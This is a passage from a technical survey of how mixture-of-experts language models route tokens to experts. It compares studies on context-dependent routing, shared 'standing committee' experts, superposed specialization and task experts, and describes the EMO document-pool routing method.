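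Xue and colleagues called this pattern context-independent specialization and saw it in DeepSeekMoE too. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, did not show it. Xue and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers made the experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a finished dense model, so the experts began alike in a model that already handled context. Mixtral didn't separate topics either. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) quotes Mixtral's developers as surprised to see no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that process it.

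### One word in two contexts

The most direct way to test whether context affects routing is to keep a word the same and change the text around it. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) did this on Switch Transformers with 8 to 128 experts per layer. It compared the router's softmax values for the same word in pairs of sentences, where the word had the same meaning in some pairs and a different meaning in others.

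The values were more alike when the meaning was the same, but the two groups overlapped, so some words took nearly the same route in both meanings. The effect was strongest in the middle layers of the encoder and much weaker in the decoder.

They also used pairs of words, mostly different ones, that people had rated for similarity in the context of particular sentences. If routing follows meaning, words rated as more similar should take more similar routes. The table gives the rank correlation between the ratings and the similarity of the routes, averaged over the five model sizes.

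| Part of the model | Words alone | Words in their sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.277 | 0.379 |
| Decoder | 0.214 | 0.230 |

Most of the encoder's correlation comes from the word alone, and adding the sentence increases it. The decoder results vary widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Adding the sentence cut the correlation from 0.300 to 0.152 with 32 experts and raised it from 0.138 to 0.256 with 128 experts.

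The weaker result for decoders may not apply to current language models, even though they are decoders, because the Switch Transformers learned to fill gaps in text rather than predict each next word. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a current decoder, the route for "apple" depends on context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick got a similar result when they placed the same six-token sentence in everyday and medical text. They believe that OpenMoE ignored context because it had not trained enough.

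The structure of a transformer explains why the effect should grow with depth. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a token's hidden state is a starting vector e, which depends only on the token, plus the sum c of everything that earlier layers have added. For two experts,

$$s_1 - s_2 = (w_1 - w_2)\cdot e + (w_1 - w_2)\cdot c.$$

A router can choose experts based on the word in early layers and the context in later ones. Suppose the first term favors expert 1 by 1.0 for the word "apple". In an early layer, a programming context might contribute −0.3 through the second term, so the word still goes to expert 1. In a later layer, where c has grown, the same context might contribute −1.4, so the word goes to expert 2. Models rescale the hidden state before routing, but this doesn't change which expert has the higher score.

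### The same few experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Specialization* that questions about law and biology mostly use the same experts, even in the later layers, where they might be expected to use different ones if context affects those layers. They gave OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite questions from MMLU, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. They recorded the router's softmax values at the last token of each question, then ranked the experts by their average value in each domain.

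Each pair of domains studied shared most of their top-ranked experts, counting eight experts per domain in OLMoE and Qwen3 and six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The overlap (experts on both lists divided by experts on either) averaged 0.87 in each model, which is seven or eight shared experts for lists of eight. The lowest value was 0.53, in Qwen3, or five to six shared experts.

They call the most constant of these experts a standing committee. An expert is a candidate if it ranks among the top k in more than 80% of the domains. The researchers then keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency of rank. The table shows the committees in three layers of each model.

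| Model | Layer | Committee size | Share of softmax weight | Share if all experts were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 4 of 64 | 66.3% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11 | 3 of 64 | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19 | 4 of 64 | 70.5% | 6.3% |
| OLMoE | 2 | 3 of 64 | 43.9% | 4.7% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 2 of 64 | 29.7% | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 16 | 3 of 64 | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 4 of 128 | 54.0% | 3.1% |
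| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33 | 5 of 128 | 67.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46 | 3 of 128 | 50.9% | 2.3% |

The committee holds less than half of the routing weight in all three OLMoE layers, although Wang, Xu and colleagues write that it consistently takes the majority. Its membership also changes with the number of experts per token. When they repeated the analysis on OLMoE with six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained, and with four, 17% remained.

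Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee experts in at least three of the nine domains, while technical terms spread over many experts. This resembles the word-level pattern in OpenMoE.

To test whether the committee matters, the researchers blocked it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had largely lost the ability to take the test. They acknowledge that they did not block other experts for comparison. Removing experts that carry most of a layer's weight would probably disrupt any model, so the test shows that the layer needs them but not what they do.

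Measuring at the last token is a bigger problem. Multiple-choice questions usually end similarly whatever the subject, often with a cue such as "Answer:", and the next token should be a letter. The last token may therefore have a similar hidden state in law and in biology, and the committee may be typical of the ends of exam questions rather than of text in general. The size of the committee's share also suggests this. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picks 6 of 64 experts, so with even loads the router would pick each expert for 9.4% of tokens. An expert picked that rarely could hardly hold 16.6% of the softmax weight, the average for a committee member in layer 3.

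Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing at the end of a prompt can be a poor guide to routing in the answer. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage on the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. Once the model began answering the exam question, its routes moved away from those of the passage. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. This increased the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but increased the loss on the model's answers substantially.

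Their explanation is that late layers encode what the model is about to write, and gpt-oss-20b begins its answers with fixed phrases whatever the question. Removing the chat formatting weakened the effect, and a chat model without a reasoning phase didn't show it. They also suggest that standing committees reflect information that all the hidden states share, perhaps the common syntax of the test questions.

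### Two solutions to the same problem

The same researchers argue that patterns of expert use are hard for people to interpret, even in long texts. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the router's choices, then measured how much the lists for pairs of solutions overlapped.

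Two solutions shared about 60% of these experts, whether they came from different models solving the same problem or from the same model solving different problems. The model that wrote a solution thus affected its routes about as much as the problem did.

This is good evidence against reading an expert list as a record of mathematical content, but weaker evidence against specialization by topic, because all 30 problems came from one mathematics competition. The problem did affect the routes, which overlapped considerably more when the same model solved the same problem twice than when it solved two different ones. In the comparison of mathematical passages with general web text described earlier, passages from different sources also tended to use less similar experts.

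### Several specialties in one expert

Lasy and colleagues offer another reason why experts look confusing. Text contains far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. An expert's subjects might be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, or unrelated, which the researchers call superposed specialization.

A small example shows that a router can produce either arrangement. Suppose each token's hidden state points along one of four perpendicular unit vectors, for code, electronics, spices and medicine. Top-1 routing splits the four subjects between two experts.

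| Arrangement | Router row of expert 1 | Router row of expert 2 | Loads on a text that is half code, half electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related subjects together | code + electronics | spices + medicine | 100% and 0% |
| Unrelated subjects together | code + spices | electronics + medicine | 50% and 50% |

In both arrangements, every token scores 1 for one expert and 0 for the other, so the routing is equally clear. A load-balancing loss computed on this text alone would penalize the first arrangement but not the second. Over a large batch with equal amounts of all four subjects, both arrangements have even loads, so the penalty comes from computing the loss on so little text.

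Lasy and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on balancing. Code and spices rarely occur together, so an expert can use the same internal numbers for both with little risk of confusing them. If it handled code and electronics, both might be active at once and interfere.

To see which arrangement real models use, the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. A sparse autoencoder represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands, and each feature ideally responds to one recognizable thing. For every expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

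An expert with one narrow subject would have all 20 features in a single group. Twenty features picked at random would cover about 16.6 groups if the groups were equally large. On average, an expert's features covered 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so they were more related than randomly picked features but still spread over many subjects. For example, one expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor commands and to herbs and spices.

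The result rules out experts with a single narrow subject, but an expert covering a broad subject such as medicine could easily have features in several of the 50 groups. The random figure may also be too high, because it would be lower if the groups differed in size. The measure therefore shows how varied an expert's subjects are, but it does not clearly distinguish a broad topic from an unrelated mixture.

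Lasy and colleagues also tested how well descriptions of an expert predict its use. They gave another language model a description and a set of passages, and asked it which passages contained tokens that went to the expert. They scored its answers with F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of the expert's passages it found. A model that always answered yes would have scored 0.26.

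| Description based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Features, grouped by what they respond to | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The token lists, which match how earlier studies looked for specialization, barely beat always answering yes in gpt-oss-20b. Features did much better, so routing follows describable patterns, but their score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained.

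### Experts for a task

Deng and colleagues, whose fine-tuning method copies routes between languages, found experts that look specific to a task. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on MMLU, and also on general English text. For each expert e, they subtracted its average routing weight on general text from its average weight on the task:

$$\Delta_e = \bar f_e^{\,\text{task}} - \bar f_e^{\,\text{general}}.$$

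In each middle layer, the eight experts with the largest positive differences became that task's experts. The mathematics lists for English, Chinese and Spanish had an average overlap of 0.458, so two languages shared about five of the eight experts. The English lists for mathematics and MMLU had an overlap of 0.054, or less than one shared expert.

These comparisons cover only one model and one pair of tasks. MMLU is itself a mixture of subjects, and the answer format may differ between the two tests. A separate experiment gives some support. When the researchers reused the experts identified for Chinese to fine-tune three models on Arabic and Bengali, about half of the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning remained.

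The mathematics experts common to all three languages received only 18.4% of the routing weight on mathematics problems in English, 18.3% in Chinese and 17.5% in Spanish. The rest went to experts outside this group, including some identified as mathematics experts in only one or two of the languages.

### Which findings conflict

The overlaps of 0.87 between subjects and 0.054 between tasks both come from versions of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and they differ mostly because of the subtraction. In this invented example, five experts divide the routing weight on three kinds of text.

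| Expert | General text | Mathematics | Knowledge questions | Mathematics minus general | Knowledge minus general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the most weight on both tasks, so ranking by weight gives a perfect overlap. After the subtraction, the top expert is 3 for mathematics and 4 for knowledge questions, so the overlap is zero. A model can have both a standing committee and task experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a similar split between a central group for grammar and question structure and other experts for specialized knowledge.

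Task experts can also have superposed specializations. An expert that the router picks unusually often for mathematics may also handle cooking terms, and the subtraction would not reveal it. Lasy and colleagues point out that studies that find experts for a language or a task show only that those experts take part in it, not that they do nothing else. The 60% overlap between mathematics solutions instead measures the influence of the author and the problem within one subject.

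Some of the findings do conflict. Xue and colleagues concluded that routing hardly depends on context, but the later tests contradict this for the models they covered. Lasy and colleagues' evidence contradicts the idea that each expert has one coherent subject, at least in the two models they examined. Wang, Xu and colleagues go further and call a central group of general experts "an inevitable emergent property of sparse computation". A model trained to keep its subjects apart would test that claim.

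### Making a document's tokens share experts

EMO, the model by Wang, Bhagia and Min that restricts each document to a pool of experts, comes close to such a test. It relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually share a subject. Other teams have instead trained separate experts on data that people had sorted into subjects such as mathematics and medicine, which requires labels for the training data and fixes the subjects in advance.

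For a document of T tokens, write p_t for the softmax values of token t over the routed experts, D for the document's pool of d experts and K_t for the experts that token t uses. The rule in each layer is then

$$D = \operatorname{top-}d\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr), \qquad \hat p_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{t,i}}{\sum_{j\in D} p_{t,j}} & i \in D, \\ 0 & i \notin D, \end{cases} \qquad K_t = \operatorname{top-}k(\hat p_t).$$

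Take a document of three tokens, four experts, a pool of two and top-1 routing.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Choice without a pool | Choice with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 | | |

The pool contains experts 1 and 2, so token C has to use expert 2, with a rescaled value of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Prediction errors on this document then train only experts 1 and 2 and their router rows. Similar documents tend to have similar averages and get similar pools, so over many documents a group of experts can specialize in a subject.

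EMO needs global load balancing because each document uses only a pool of the experts, which makes even loads within a document impossible. Suppose a document uses a pool of 16 of EMO's 127 routed experts, with its choices and softmax values spread evenly over the 16. A load-balancing loss computed on that document alone would be 127 × 16 × (1/16)² ≈ 7.9, compared with 1 for even loads, and it would keep pushing tokens out of the pool. If the loads f_i are computed across all processors and the pools of different documents together cover the experts evenly, then every f_i is 1/127 and the loss is 1.

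**Pool size.** The table shows why EMO varies its pool size at random between documents. It gives MMLU scores for models of the same size trained on only 130 billion tokens, each tested with different numbers of experts.

| Pool size in training | 8 experts kept | 16 | 32 | 64 | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

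With a fixed pool, the model did best with exactly 32 experts and lost three points when all of them were available.

**Keeping only some experts.** To choose experts for a subject, the researchers ran a small set of example questions through the model, averaged the softmax values and kept the highest-ranked experts in each layer. On MMLU, the EMO trained on 1 trillion tokens lost about 1 point with 25% of its experts and 3 points with 12.5%, while a standard model lost 10 and 15. On GSM8K, EMO scored 12.0 with all its experts, 11.7 with 32, 12.2 with 16 and 6.9 with 8. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model when it kept many experts, but the model's performance still dropped sharply when it kept few, so poor selection wasn't the only cause.

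The MMLU averages leave out the category "other", which mixes unrelated subjects. In that category, subsets of 32 and 8 experts from the EMO trained on 130 billion tokens did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. This would be expected if the experts had specialized by subject, because no small group would then cover general knowledge.

The researchers also sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routes. The standard model's clusters were word classes such as prepositions, proper names and forms of "to be", while EMO's were subjects such as health, news reporting, US politics, and film and book reviews. A second test used 20 million web documents labeled with 24 subjects and measured how similarly each pair of subjects used the experts. Most pairs had cosine similarities above 0.6 in the standard model, while similarities in EMO were mostly below 0.4,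 especially in later layers. Early layers separated subjects poorly in both models.

Heavy sharing between subjects is therefore not inevitable. EMO has one shared expert that processes every token and may take over common work, but the standard model has one too. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two and still had the largest committees in most of the layers compared above.

### What the pool costs and what it assumes

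Wang, Bhagia and Min say EMO matches the standard model when both use all their experts. The scores are close, but EMO is slightly behind on four of the five sets of tests.

| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
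| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Any one of these gaps could be noise, but EMO trails on the same four at both training lengths, so the pool probably hurts performance slightly. One possible cause is that some tokens, such as token C in the example, can't use the expert that suits them best. Another is that the pool depends on the whole document, so early in the document it gives the model a hint about the words that follow. The hint is much coarser than the leak in expert-choice routing, but the model doesn't have it when writing new text.

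The EMO paper says that the approach needs no human-defined priors, but also calls document boundaries a "weak supervisory signal". Both descriptions are fair. Nobody labels a document's subject or specifies which documents belong together, so EMO meets the definition of learning without prior knowledge that Lepikhin and colleagues used for languages. Most training data also already includes document boundaries. But an ordinary router doesn't use this information, and the boundaries exist because people wrote texts about particular things. The rule that a document's tokens should share experts is also an assumption about how to divide work usefully, and it fits a page about kidney disease better than a long forum thread that wanders between subjects.
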